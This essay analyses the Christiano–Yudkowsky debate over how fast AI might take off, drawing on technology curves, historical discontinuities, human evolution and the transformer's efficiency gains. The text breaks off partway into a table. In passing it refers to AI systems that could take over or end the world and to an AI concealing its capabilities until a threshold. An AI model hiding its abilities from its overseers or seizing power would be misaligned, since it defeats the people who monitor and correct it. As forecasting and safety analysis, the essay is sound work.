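The three objections fit into a chain that Yudkowsky mentions in passing, in which technology produces cognition (the ability to think and solve problems) and cognition produces impact on the world. He thinks that when people do find inputs converting smoothly into outputs, the conversion is usually of a different kind. Later in the log he grants that if the curves for technology, cognition and the environment were all smooth, people should be able to make a lot of money from a more primitive version of anything that could take over the world. Yudkowsky therefore needs only one sharp bend somewhere in the chain, because Christiano's argument depends on every link being reasonably smooth.

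A formula helps show how steep the chain would have to be. Suppose impact equals the level of technology raised to some power *k*, with both measured as a share of the incredibly intelligent AI's level. The larger *k* is, the more the last few per cent of the technology matter. The formula is only an illustration, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky used it or gave a value for *k*.

| Power *k* | Impact at 99% of the technology | Impact at 95% | Impact at 90% |
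|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 45 | 64% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

If *k* is 10, a system with 95% of the technology has 60% of the impact, which is close to what Christiano has in mind. If *k* is 100, it has 0.6%, and almost nobody outside the field would notice it. Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of repeatedly pushing the intuition that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. In the formula, this holds if *k* is below about 45.

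A value of 45 can come from combining two relationships that each look much less extreme. If cognition rises as the seventh power of technology, and impact as the seventh power of cognition, then *k* is 49. A system with 95% of the technology then has 70% of the cognition and 8% of the impact. Someone who studied only one of these relationships might find Christiano's intuition reasonable.

However, no value of *k* makes Christiano's second premise entirely false. Every curve in the table is continuous, so a precursor that is similar enough to the final system always has nearly the full impact. A larger *k* only means that the precursor has to be more similar, and so probably arrives later. Yudkowsky's concealment example doesn't fit any value of *k*, because an AI below the threshold does no damage at all, however close to it the AI is.

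How long the world spends near the top of the curve depends on how fast technology improves. If the level of technology rises 5% a year, a system at 95% of the final level arrives about a year before the final one. If it doubles every year, the gap is 27 days. In the additive model of the economy, a takeoff is slow only if AI output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year. If impact means AI output, growth stays under that limit when *k* is below about 24 for technology that improves 5% a year, or below about 12 for technology that improves 10% a year. So a precursor could meet Yudkowsky's threshold of 10% of the impact and the takeoff could still be fast by Christiano's test.

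### Are the historical examples real counterexamples?

Yudkowsky says he has trouble thinking of a clear case where a precursor with 95% of the technology had at least 10% of the impact, and lists several where it did not. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10% of its market value, and which paper had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and led, a year earlier, to a currency with 10% as many transactions. He says people experimented with nuclear systems before the first critical pile but got little net power from them. He also says the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

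Amazon is the least convincing of these examples. A company's market value depends on how rewards are split within its industry, and often one firm takes most of them even if its rivals have nearly the same ideas and technology. Amazon also took decades to grow from the online bookshop it was in 1995, so the world had plenty of notice of online shopping. Yudkowsky concedes that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their crowning technology, even though no company built 90% of Amazon's website and got 10% of its market value. Christiano's argument is about whole industries, since he wants to know what AI in general will have done to the economy. Yudkowsky's question about single companies matters more for whether one project could pull far ahead.

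Bitcoin is better evidence. Cryptographers had published proposals for digital cash for years, and none of them produced anything like it. However, e-gold was already letting people send money over the internet more than a decade earlier. Unlike Bitcoin, it depended on a company that the authorities could shut down, which supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. But Bitcoin's own impact started near zero. The network began running in January 2009, and in May 2010 somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. People could watch it grow for years before governments had to take it seriously.

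The Flyer and the pile resemble Bitcoin in this respect. The Flyer's longest flight in December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and the Wrights had flown gliders under control the year before. The pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in December 1942 at about half a watt, too little to light a torch. Both crossed a real threshold, and their nearly complete predecessors had not done a tenth of what they did, but neither had a large immediate effect on the world. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* reports that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, and that the technology then improves very quickly. The page presents this as an impression from the cases the group had come across, not a rigorous finding.

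Christiano made a similar point when he and Yudkowsky discussed Codex in their live conversation. He thought the key question for a discontinuity is whether people build the first version of a system before or after it would be a really big deal. He answered that they build it somewhat before, and it gradually becomes a bigger deal as they improve it. On this view, the Flyer's leap from not flying to flying is harmless, because flying was still nearly useless at the time.

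Yudkowsky would presumably answer that AI need not wait decades for better engines. Once someone has a working artificial brain, he says, they can make one a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many processors, and it can run some thoughts ten thousand times as fast. AI could then go from a weak first version to a powerful one so quickly that passing through a stage like the Flyer's would not support Christiano's argument.

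Nuclear weapons are a much stronger example than the pile, because the first working version could destroy a city. AI Impacts estimates that the jump in explosive power for a given weight equaled thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, and the estimate stays above three thousand years when the group changes its assumptions about the trend. Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his argument. The exception is arguably a little weaker than it seems, because the American military could already destroy a city with hundreds of aircraft. Its bombers had burned down much of Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries in March 1945, five months before Hiroshima.

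The jump in explosive power came from a new source of energy. The chain reaction, which either sustains itself or dies out, does not explain the jump, because older explosives rely on chain reactions too, as AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, nothing in nature lies between the two, and the group sees no obvious counterpart to this in AI. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* gives further reasons to have expected the jump. War depends heavily on how much energy a weapon releases for its weight, and the physics of the chain reaction makes it hard to build a worse nuclear weapon. Nuclear power stations use the same source of energy and do not seem to have caused a major discontinuity. The writer considers the case for a jump much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology.

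Thresholds also exist outside weapons. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* includes a large jump in the time it takes to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record, because none could fly far enough. The first one that could cross non-stop was already much faster than any ship, so the record fell suddenly. If the Wright Flyer had had the range in 1903, there would have been no such jump, because it was hardly faster than a ship. AI could follow the same pattern if it became superhuman at many tasks while still lacking one ability it needed to make use of the rest.

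### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the objection about shares of technology late in the conversation. Yudkowsky had suggested that the prototype that ends the world might have no predecessor that contained 90% of its technology and earned a trillion dollars, and asked whether Christiano's view was largely about ruling this out. Christiano said he had no strong view about "containing 90% of the technology". He mainly claimed that whatever the world-ending prototype does, earlier systems "could do practically the same thing". For example, if the prototype can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier a system could do it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to reach superintelligence.

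The reply answers the first objection, that a system with 19 of 20 insights might be useless. If "slightly worse" means slightly worse at doing things, a useless system isn't the slightly worse AI that Christiano meant. The historical examples change too, since by this standard the predecessor of Bitcoin is e-gold rather than an unused cryptography paper, and the predecessor of the atomic bomb is the incendiary raid.

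But the reply also changes which premise needs defending. If the slightly worse AI can do practically the same things, it is close to obvious that it could have practically the same impact, apart from thresholds like the one in the concealment example. But it is no longer obvious that such an AI will exist years beforehand. Yudkowsky readily granted that there would be precursors with similar parts, but not that there would be precursors with similar abilities, which would contradict his whole picture of the future. The argument looks more secure than it is if the reader accepts the first premise with parts in mind and the second with abilities in mind.

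In Christiano's example, the time a system needs to reach superintelligence falls from a month to a day over some years. If that took three years, the time needed would fall by about two thirds each year. That is rapid, though not unheard of in computing, and people could look for such a trend. In the conversation, Christiano used the example to explain what he meant and gave no evidence for it.

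### Whether smooth progress is the default

The two premises are brief, so much depends on how plausible smooth progress is before considering the details of AI. Christiano rejects the idea that the arguments for a fast takeoff might be convincing together even if each is weak, because each is "perfectly consistent with the continuous change story".

This is too quick, because a fact that is consistent with a slow takeoff is still evidence for a fast one if a fast takeoff would make it more likely. Ten heads in a row are consistent with a fair coin, but they should still make one suspicious of the coin. Weak arguments can also add up when any one of them would be enough. Christiano answers nine, and if each had an independent 10% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 61%. They are clearly not independent, because several rely on some crucial ability appearing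 all at once. If they were either all sound or all unsound, the chance would stay at 10%. Christiano's own probability of a fast takeoff, about one in three, lies between these two figures, so he evidently gave the arguments for it more weight than the essay's wording suggests.

Yudkowsky complains that Christiano never argues for his default assumption that smooth outputs are normal. He thinks the essay starts from that default, finds a reason why each case that wasn't smooth might not apply, and then returns to the default as though it had passed a test. He suspects that readers are picturing a competitive manufacturing industry, where many small innovations add up to a 10% improvement on some benchmark every year. If Christiano had named that industry as his model, people could have asked whether AI resembles it. Yudkowsky swaps the defaults in his "mirror-universe essay" to show that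 Christiano's argument relies on an assumption he hasn't defended.

The charge is partly unfair, because Christiano does give a general reason for his default. He argues that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something, so if many people are trying to make it and the worse version is almost as good, someone will make the worse version first. He also thinks this has a great historical track record. The argument should fail when few people are trying or when the worse version is not almost as good. But Yudkowsky disputes that the worse version would be almost as good, so the general reason cannot settle their disagreement.

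*Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* is in effect part of the mirror-universe essay, written as a parable. In it, a Gradualist and a Catastrophist argue about the future of explosives. Readers are supposed to forget that nuclear weapons are real and ask whether either character's arguments make sense given what the two of them know. The characters can see from the Sun that a much greater source of power exists, but they do not understand how it works. The writer thinks we are in the same position with AI. Humans show that general intelligence is possible, but we have neither a clear theory of it nor direct evidence that there will be a jump.

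The parable is effective against anyone who treats past smoothness as a guarantee, since the Gradualist would have had centuries of steady progress in explosives on his side. But it doesn't show that the Gradualist reasoned badly, because the author chose the one technology in which the jump turned out to be enormous. A similar parable about ships or chess programs would make the Catastrophist look foolish, and we don't know in advance whether AI will progress like those technologies or like explosives.

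Counting many examples is one way to avoid choosing a convenient one. For *Discontinuous progress in history*, AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large and robust jumps. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps should be rarer in technology generally. The author expected errors in the details but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events. Some of the jumps were in features that matter little by themselves. For example, the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, sent shells about 40 kilometres up, six times the previous record for height, but had little military value. This is consistent with Christiano's claim that features nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. He expects developers to optimise AI for usefulness.

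The count leaves out the kind of case Yudkowsky cares about most. AI Impacts treats a jump in a measure that was already rising separately from the start of a new measure, such as the number of scooters going from zero to one. Jumps in existing trends are rare, but everything that starts from zero has to start at some point. If AGI is a further step along the trends that today's AI is already on, the low rate applies to it. If it is the first example of something new, as Yudkowsky believes, the low rate is of little use, and we need to know how powerful first examples usually are. They usually have little practical value, though nuclear weapons are a frightening exception.

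Theory could also justify expecting smooth progress by default. If progress consists of hundreds of small improvements by different people, their sizes average out and the total rises smoothly. This doesn't happen if one improvement is worth as much as all the others combined. The argument therefore depends on AI advancing through many small contributions, and someone who expects a single decisive one has no reason to accept it. Smooth growth in world output is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky also expects output to stay smooth until the end.

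Without such a theory, people tend to fall back on analogies. Alexander calls this "reference class tennis", in which one side says that AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution and will therefore be slow, and the other says that it is an evolutionary step like the one that led to humans and will therefore be fast. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky had already listed most of the competing analogies in a 2013 paper and concluded that they were too contradictory to settle anything. He and Christiano both still used them in 2021.

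Yudkowsky says that Christiano is proposing a specific curve from technology to impact and hiding it under the word "default". He wants people to describe the mechanism instead. He asks what kind of AI could double the world economy over four years without being general enough to end the world, and why nobody would build the more general kind in the meantime. The essay, as he quotes it, doesn't answer this in detail. But Yudkowsky doesn't derive a specific curve for AI in the rebuttal either. He describes ways the smooth story could fail, and relies mostly on human evolution and his earlier writing to argue that it will.

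Christiano thought there should be evidence for or against a sudden takeoff well before the world ends. He told Yudkowsky that if the world can end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also be appearing out of nowhere, and that if they never do, we have reason to expect smooth progress. He guessed that Yudkowsky would blame bureaucracy for their absence. Yudkowsky agreed that bureaucracy was part of the reason, but said the system that ends the world would also be the first to have some crucial property, such as the ability to improve itself fast enough that its progress doesn't die out. If he is right, we can't infer much about when a system will acquire that property from smooth growth in the value of ordinary AI products.

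## Humans and chimpanzees: what evolution shows about sudden jumps

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. Their brains are similar in design, and the human brain is only about three and a half times as large. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees have no technology beyond simple tools. People who expect a fast takeoff cite this more than any other example, because a modest improvement in a mind seems to have enormously expanded what it could do. If AI develops the same way, a system at the chimpanzee stage will be worth little to the economy, and a slightly better one will take over the world.

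One version of the argument compares computing power. In a podcast interview quoted in *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?*, a survey of the debate, Christiano described a sequence from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, with roughly ten times the computing power at each step. The survey lists 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 86 billion for humans, only about three times as many. If the computing power behind leading AI systems quadrupled every year, developers would cover a threefold gap in about ten months.

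Christiano thought this comparison was the best argument for a fast takeoff, although he considered the analogy weak.

### Christiano's answer: evolution was not aiming at usefulness

Christiano says chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution never selected them for usefulness. It selected them for leaving descendants, which depends on finding food, avoiding danger and getting on with other chimpanzees. A talent for technology or science would hardly help with that. It must help a little, or humans would never have evolved. But the benefit is small enough that a few simple changes might make chimpanzees far better at science even though selection would barely have favoured those changes.

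What evolution favours can also change quickly as an animal and its surroundings change. Suppose a company designs phones only for call quality, then one year starts to care about photographs. Its cameras will improve dramatically within a few models because it can use existing chips and lenses. Someone who looked only at the photographs would see a sudden jump, even though electronics had not suddenly advanced.

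Christiano has two replies to the objection that evolution was selecting for fitness all along and that a species that has taken over the planet is extremely fit. First, evolution cannot select skills for their value to an animal's distant descendants. Second, it acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing their knowledge to the next generation, even though the group benefits enormously.

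AI developers, by contrast, will try to make their systems useful at every stage. If scientific ability is valuable, they will look for it from the beginning, so an AI with a chimpanzee's overall intelligence should already be a passable scientist. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Christiano said it was conceivable that a brain only as smart as a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete humans at both. He therefore expects usefulness to rise much more steadily in AI than it did in evolution.

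This explains how evolution could have produced a jump even if intelligence is an ordinary technology. To show that intelligence is one, Christiano still needs his general claim that whatever people are trying hard to improve tends to improve smoothly.

Christiano briefly adds that the prior probability of his story limits how much the human case can teach us about intelligence. Suppose intelligence is either jumpy by nature or an ordinary technology. If it is jumpy, we should expect something like the leap from chimpanzees to humans. If it is ordinary, we should expect the leap only if something like Christiano's story is true, which has probability *p*. Seeing the leap then multiplies the odds that intelligence is jumpy by at most 1/*p*. Someone who began with a 20% probability of jumpiness should move to 22% if *p* is nine tenths, 33% if *p* is one half, and 71% if *p* is one tenth.

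Yudkowsky replies that theories often don't deserve a high prior probability when they explain away the few awkward observations we have. Neither he nor Christiano puts a number on that probability. Christiano's explanation is less contrived than this reply suggests, because few would dispute that selection on chimpanzees did not favour engineering. It is less certain that a change in what evolution favoured could produce so large a leap by itself.

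### Yudkowsky's reply: such designs exist

Yudkowsky agrees that evolution wasn't trying to make either species useful, but he thinks chimpanzees are useless because they lack general intelligence. Building the first nuclear plant required mastering physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor had practised, and natural selection could hardly have trained one animal in each subject separately. Humans built it with brains that evolution had selected for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans.

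Yudkowsky argues that human evolution shows something about which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must provide them. In his words, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side." AI researchers might find something similar, a core of generality, before weaker systems have had time to transform the economy.

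Yudkowsky also asks why no other primate can learn to drive a car, even with ten times a human's accident rate. Driving depends mostly on seeing and judging distances, abilities that were strongly selected for in animals that live partly in trees. If chimpanzees were useless only because they hadn't been selected for the relevant skills, they should be tolerable drivers. This is a reasonable challenge, but nobody has bred primates for driving, and Christiano could reply that breeding them for it might require only simple changes.

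Yudkowsky criticises Christiano's method because Christiano never says how investment turned into ability in human evolution, or how the same components would combine when people build AI. He asks whether it is unfair to demand this much rigour, but says he made this kind of argument himself in a technical report eight years earlier.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats intelligence as something that gives a return on investment and asks what history implies about that return. When Yudkowsky announced the report, he gave the growth of the human brain as an example. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Selection would have stopped enlarging it once the benefit of extra tissue no longer outweighed the energy that tissue used. Yudkowsky infers that the return on extra tissue was rising as brains grew,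 presumably because their wiring was improving. He explicitly rejects reading the growth as a direct measure of how much intelligence a larger brain provides, so his case does not depend on a simple comparison of sizes.

This is only partial evidence about the curve. The return is also measured in descendants rather than technology, and it could have risen because people lived in larger groups, where being better at dealing with others was an advantage. The 2013 report proposed formal curves as the next step for people on every side of the debate. Yudkowsky had therefore only begun to supply in his own work what he was asking of Christiano.

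Yudkowsky concedes some of Christiano's point, agreeing that we should expect a somewhat different path when people are deliberately trying to build general systems. His examples are GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and many Atari games without being told the rules. In 2021 he considered neither as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, but thought both handled a wider range of tasks than an animal at a similar stage would. He attributes this to gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. He says this method can memorise shallow patterns from huge datasets much faster than evolution can add genes.

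Yudkowsky accepts that such training leads somewhat further in the direction Christiano describes, at least for systems that are just large stacks of transformers, like GPT-3. He thinks MuZero, which uses its network to search through possible moves, is different. He does not accept that shallow systems must transform the economy before someone finds a deeper design.

### How well the biology supports the comparison

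The figures for brain size are sound. A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres, and a modern human's is about 1,350. Work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues indicates that a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, which supports the claim that the design is broadly the same. But the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to intelligence. African elephants have about 250 billion, nearly three times as many as humans, but almost all are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. In the cerebral cortex, elephants have only about a third as many neurons as humans.

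The claim of "not too many genes" is harder to check. The first detailed comparison of the two genomes, in 2005, found about 35 million differences in single letters and another 5 million places where one species had gained or lost a stretch of DNA. Roughly half of these changes happened in the human lineage. Most of them probably do nothing, and nobody knows how many matter for intelligence. A small change can have a large physical effect. When researchers put ARHGAP11B, a gene that humans have and chimpanzees lack, into marmoset fetuses, the outer layer of the brain grew larger and more folded, but this does not show that the animals would have been more intelligent.

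Humans also did not evolve from chimpanzees, so comparing the two living species leaves out the stages in between. *Australopithecus*, which lived about three million years ago, had a brain only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo erectus* had one perhaps two thirds the size of ours. It made stone handaxes, spread from Africa across much of Asia and survived for well over a million years. Yudkowsky calls it "a slightly worse human", and it supports his argument better than the chimpanzee does, because it was a true precursor with most of our brain size but had far less than a tenth of the effect we have on the world today.

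But the same could be said of our own species for most of its history. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Before then, people with essentially modern brains lived by hunting and gathering. They settled most of the world and probably helped wipe out many large animals, but their economy did not double every few decades. Better brains made modern civilisation possible, but they evidently did not produce it quickly.

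Someone who expects a fast takeoff can answer that early humans were simply untrained. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* distinguishes how much someone is able to learn from how capable they are at their peak. Cavemen may have been close to modern people in their ability to learn but far behind in what they could do. A chimpanzee raised among humans does not become an engineer, whereas a Stone Age baby presumably could, which is a good reason not to dismiss the biological difference. But the baby would depend on teachers, books and tools that took thousands of years to accumulate, so any comparison with AI has to consider where the AI's knowledge comes from.

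### Learning from one another

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans are cleverer than other apes mainly because they are much better at learning from one another. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children, but a general advantage in intelligence should have shown up on the physical tasks too.

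The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how such an advantage could grow. Once a group has a stock of useful knowledge about cooking, hunting and tools, people who learn well from others do better, so selection favours bigger brains and better social learning. These then add to the stock. The process has trouble starting, because a large brain isn't worth having when there is little to learn, and little knowledge accumulates until animals have the brains for it. Chimpanzees learn some techniques from each other, but they seem never to have reached the point where knowledge builds on itself.

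This account could support either side, depending on why other species never developed culture as humans did. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo, whose request later prompted Yudkowsky's rebuttal, gives a 45% chance that the main reason is the one Christiano needs, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills in animals like chimpanzees. Language, for example, is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and the listener may be lied to or may never return the favour. Ngo notes that many altruistic behaviours evolved despite such obstacles, often by starting among relatives, so he finds it odd that culture did not.

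Ngo gives 40% to the possibility that cultural skills are of little use until an animal is already nearly human in other ways, and 15% to the possibility that they are too complex for simpler minds to acquire. Either would suggest that abilities can appear rapidly once the right foundations exist, even if somebody has been looking for them all along. He calls the numbers very rough, but he puts slightly more than half of his probability on these two explanations, which favour a fast takeoff.

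The idea that culture suddenly becomes useful draws on simulations by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland of what happens when individuals copy one another imperfectly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through nine successful copies on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% the average is 19, and at 99% it is 99. Steady improvement in copying can therefore sharply increase how long knowledge survives.

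One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so animals that gradually got better at copying would acquire more skills gradually, not in a jump. Ngo thought this a good point, but replied that accurate copying probably matters more when some skills build on others. A technique that requires ten separate skills has a 35% chance of being passed on intact if each skill is copied correctly 90% of the time, and a 90% chance if each is copied correctly 99% of the time.

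I think culture weakens the analogy with today's AI. Chimpanzees had little knowledge to learn and little ability to learn it, and each lack made the other harder to overcome. Language models train on an enormous amount of human writing from the start, so developers can benefit immediately from any improvement in the models' ability to use it. An AI that passes a threshold for learning from others also competes with a civilisation that already does this, whereas the first humans to pass it had no such competitor.

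AI progress could still jump if AI systems began to accumulate knowledge of their own. Copies of a program can share what they have learned almost perfectly and much faster than people can teach one another. If such sharing became useful only after many other improvements, progress could accelerate very suddenly. *What role should evolutionary analogies play* reports a similar argument from the writer calebo, in which a species spends a long time getting better at learning alone, then improves very rapidly once it can also learn from others.

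### Would developers overlook something similar?

Christiano's answer works only if developers pursue usefulness more consistently than evolution did. Ngo gives a 30% chance that they will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He also gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. If Christiano's answer needs both claims to be true, and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of working.

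Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. When a reader asked why, he said that the more detailed the argument became, the less confident he was that he was arguing about the right thing. The wording had also confused some readers, who thought that if simple changes could transform an animal, that was evidence for a jump. Ngo explained that he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. If many species could have changed in this way, evolution had missed an easy improvement, which a breeder selecting for it could have produced much more gradually.

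He suggested imagining someone breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than ours was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump. A reader who sided with Christiano compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly because physics already involves so much mathematics. The student's algebra improves suddenly, but nobody would call the earlier lack of it an oversight, because the student was trying to learn physics. On this view, even clumsy developers would tend to make steady progress towards usefulness because, unlike evolution, they select for it, so it doesn't matter whether they are cleverer than evolution.

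But developers may not know what to select for. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it would benefit chimpanzees enormously. Researchers have made this kind of mistake before. Much of the field lost interest in neural networks, which now dominate AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the networks' limitations in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. An overlooked idea can also have a larger effect when researchers finally find it, if computing power has grown in the meantime and the idea makes better use of that power.

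A deeper difficulty is that developers may be unable to train an AI directly for usefulness. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and it learned to translate and answer questions as a by-product. If developers reach AGI in a similar way, by training on something easy to measure and hoping the skills generalise, its usefulness could jump for much the same reason that ours did. Christiano had anticipated part of this argument. He accepted that what is rewarded often changes suddenly within a single training run, but said this does not happen to the AI research community as a whole, because researchers can try many systems and develop the useful ones further, even if nobody designed a particular skill. Ngo replies that the community's past record may not be a good guide once systems generalise in ways their makers understand poorly.

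One of his footnotes lends some support to Christiano's argument. An animal has to be competent at everything it needs to survive, so a brilliant chimpanzee that could not find food would leave no descendants. An AI that cannot do half of a job can still be valuable, because people can do that half. Developers can therefore profit from uneven, incomplete systems that evolution could never have kept alive, and adding a missing ability need not transform everything at once.

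### From one successful case to a forecast

The human case is the only one of its kind we have. *What role should evolutionary analogies play* describes an argument by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion. Yudkowsky infers from our existence that designs like ours are fairly easy to reach, but we might be the result of an extraordinary accident. Shulman and Bostrom note that some ways of reasoning about observers favour worlds where intelligence is common, and that complex learning evolved separately in several groups of animals. The evidence from animal learning is weakest for the step from chimpanzees to humans, since only one lineage is known to have built a technological civilisation.

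Even if human general intelligence arose by accident, it proves that such a design is possible. Yudkowsky's argument establishes at least that a physical system can be general enough to learn nuclear physics even though none of its ancestors were selected for that ability, and that such a system can evolve from an animal with most of the same machinery. Anyone who claimed that each field of work must require its own separately developed AI would have to explain how humans work in many fields without a separately evolved brain for each.

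It doesn't follow that AI researchers will find such a design suddenly. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes the inference from human evolution to AI. Evolution slowly built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and the inference is that AI training will likewise build something that gains abilities faster than training can add them. But evolution and AI training differ in an important way. Most of what an animal learns dies with it because its genes do not record it, a handicap that human culture largely removed. AI training never had this handicap, because developers can copy everything a network has learned into its successor.

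We also can't infer from the human case how long a jump in AI would take. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years. If we scale that down to 20 years of AI research, the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees becomes about three months, the history of *Homo sapiens* about four days, and the time since farming began about four hours. But even the shortest of these periods lasted 12,000 actual years, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one way of converting them. Someone who already expects a fast takeoff can find a suitably short period in the evolutionary record, but that doesn't show that AI development will follow the same timescale.

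## Whether AGI depends on one decisive insight

A fast takeoff would be easy to explain if AGI depended on one undiscovered insight. AI would be of limited use until someone found that insight, however much companies spent, and then it would suddenly work. Christiano calls such an insight the "secret sauce" and doubts that there is one, because technologies have rarely depended on a single missing idea. The AI applications built by 2018, which seem to him the closest analogies to AGI, had also depended relatively little on key insights.

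Christiano allows for an exception if one of the other arguments for a fast takeoff is right, and two of those arguments include a possible missing ingredient. One is that AI will take off once it crosses a universality threshold, above which a system can keep learning to arbitrarily high capability given enough time. The other is that AI will come to understand the world all at once.

### How often one insight is decisive

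Christiano asked people who expected a fast takeoff to name the historical examples that best fitted their view. Yudkowsky lists humans and chimpanzees twice, along with fission weapons, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2, and the Wright brothers' focus on stability and use of a wind tunnel. He also suggests, with a question mark, that transformers were the key to predicting text.

Nuclear fission is the best example of a decisive insight. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938, and no amount of work on ordinary explosives would have produced an atomic bomb without it. Turning the discovery into a working bomb still took another six and a half years and an enormous industrial project. The Wright brothers had a better way of working rather than one crucial idea. Yudkowsky describes AlphaFold 2 as a combination of "many secret sauces", which probably had precedents scattered around the field but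 which only DeepMind knew how to put together. Such know-how could put one company far ahead of its rivals, but it isn't a single essential insight.

The list shows that decisive insights occur, not how common they are. Christiano had only called them uncommon.

In the discussion of the essay, a reader restated the secret sauce idea in terms of algorithms. People may be solving a problem with a method that needs steeply more computation as the problem grows, until somebody finds a method whose needs grow more slowly. The reader proposed looking for such discoveries that had also cut the computation needed for problems of the usual size by a factor of about a hundred. Christiano knew of none that had mattered much economically. He said that if they were common, it would probably change his view a lot, and that even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff. The reader could offer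 only a niche result from unpublished research.

In the live conversation, Yudkowsky gave the smaller example of an AI system that doesn't work until somebody tells its developers about batch normalization, a technique that makes networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time in individual projects, but he didn't expect it to happen to the best systems in the world, because their developers have already made the easy improvements.

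### The transformer as a test case

Before 2017, the best language programs mostly used recurrent networks, especially a type called the LSTM. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, carries what it has read forward in a memory of limited size, and tends to lose track of earlier material. Because it has to take the words in order, the work is hard to spread across many processors. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which the GPT models use, lets each word draw directly on any earlier word and handles all the words of a training passage at once. Researchers had already been adding attention, the mechanism for looking back at other words, to recurrent networks for a few years, and the transformer's new step was to remove the recurrence.

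Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether scaling curves, which show how a model's errors fall as it gets bigger, would look distinctive when AI reached the core of generality. Yudkowsky uses that term for compact cognitive machinery that, once found, works across very many domains. He asked in return whether the curves jump in an interesting way when one adds transformers. Christiano said not really, though he had only one good graph in mind and was partly predicting what others would show. He thought transformers helped significantly on the tasks of the time, but not hugely compared with continuing to make models bigger. He added that when transformers arrived, people had not yet begun testing models on the tasks where transformers help most.

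Yudkowsky replied that this would not contradict his view much. He said the technology that ends the world might also begin without a big jump on existing tasks, then scale much faster on tasks that few people cared about yet. In a later conversation, another participant suggested that Yudkowsky's view implied huge kinks in the curves for programming and mathematics, caused by a local discovery with far more impact than the transformer. Yudkowsky said such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but that his view did not require them.

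*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer cut the computation needed to train a model to a given standard by a factor of about seven. By this estimate, the transformer was one large improvement among many, accounting for roughly 20% of the gains from better algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got a much higher figure from experiments. They trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and compared how quickly each improved with more compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to larger models, they estimate a factor of about 77 at 2017 computing budgets. They also removed four of the main improvements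 made to transformers since 2017, which made the model less efficient by about the same factor at every size they tested.

The table shows how they account for the gains of 2012 to 2023, at the computing budgets typical of notable models in 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The last column converts each gain into years of growth in those budgets, using Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 4.1-fold a year.

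| Change | Cut in compute needed | Share of total gain | Equivalent growth in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
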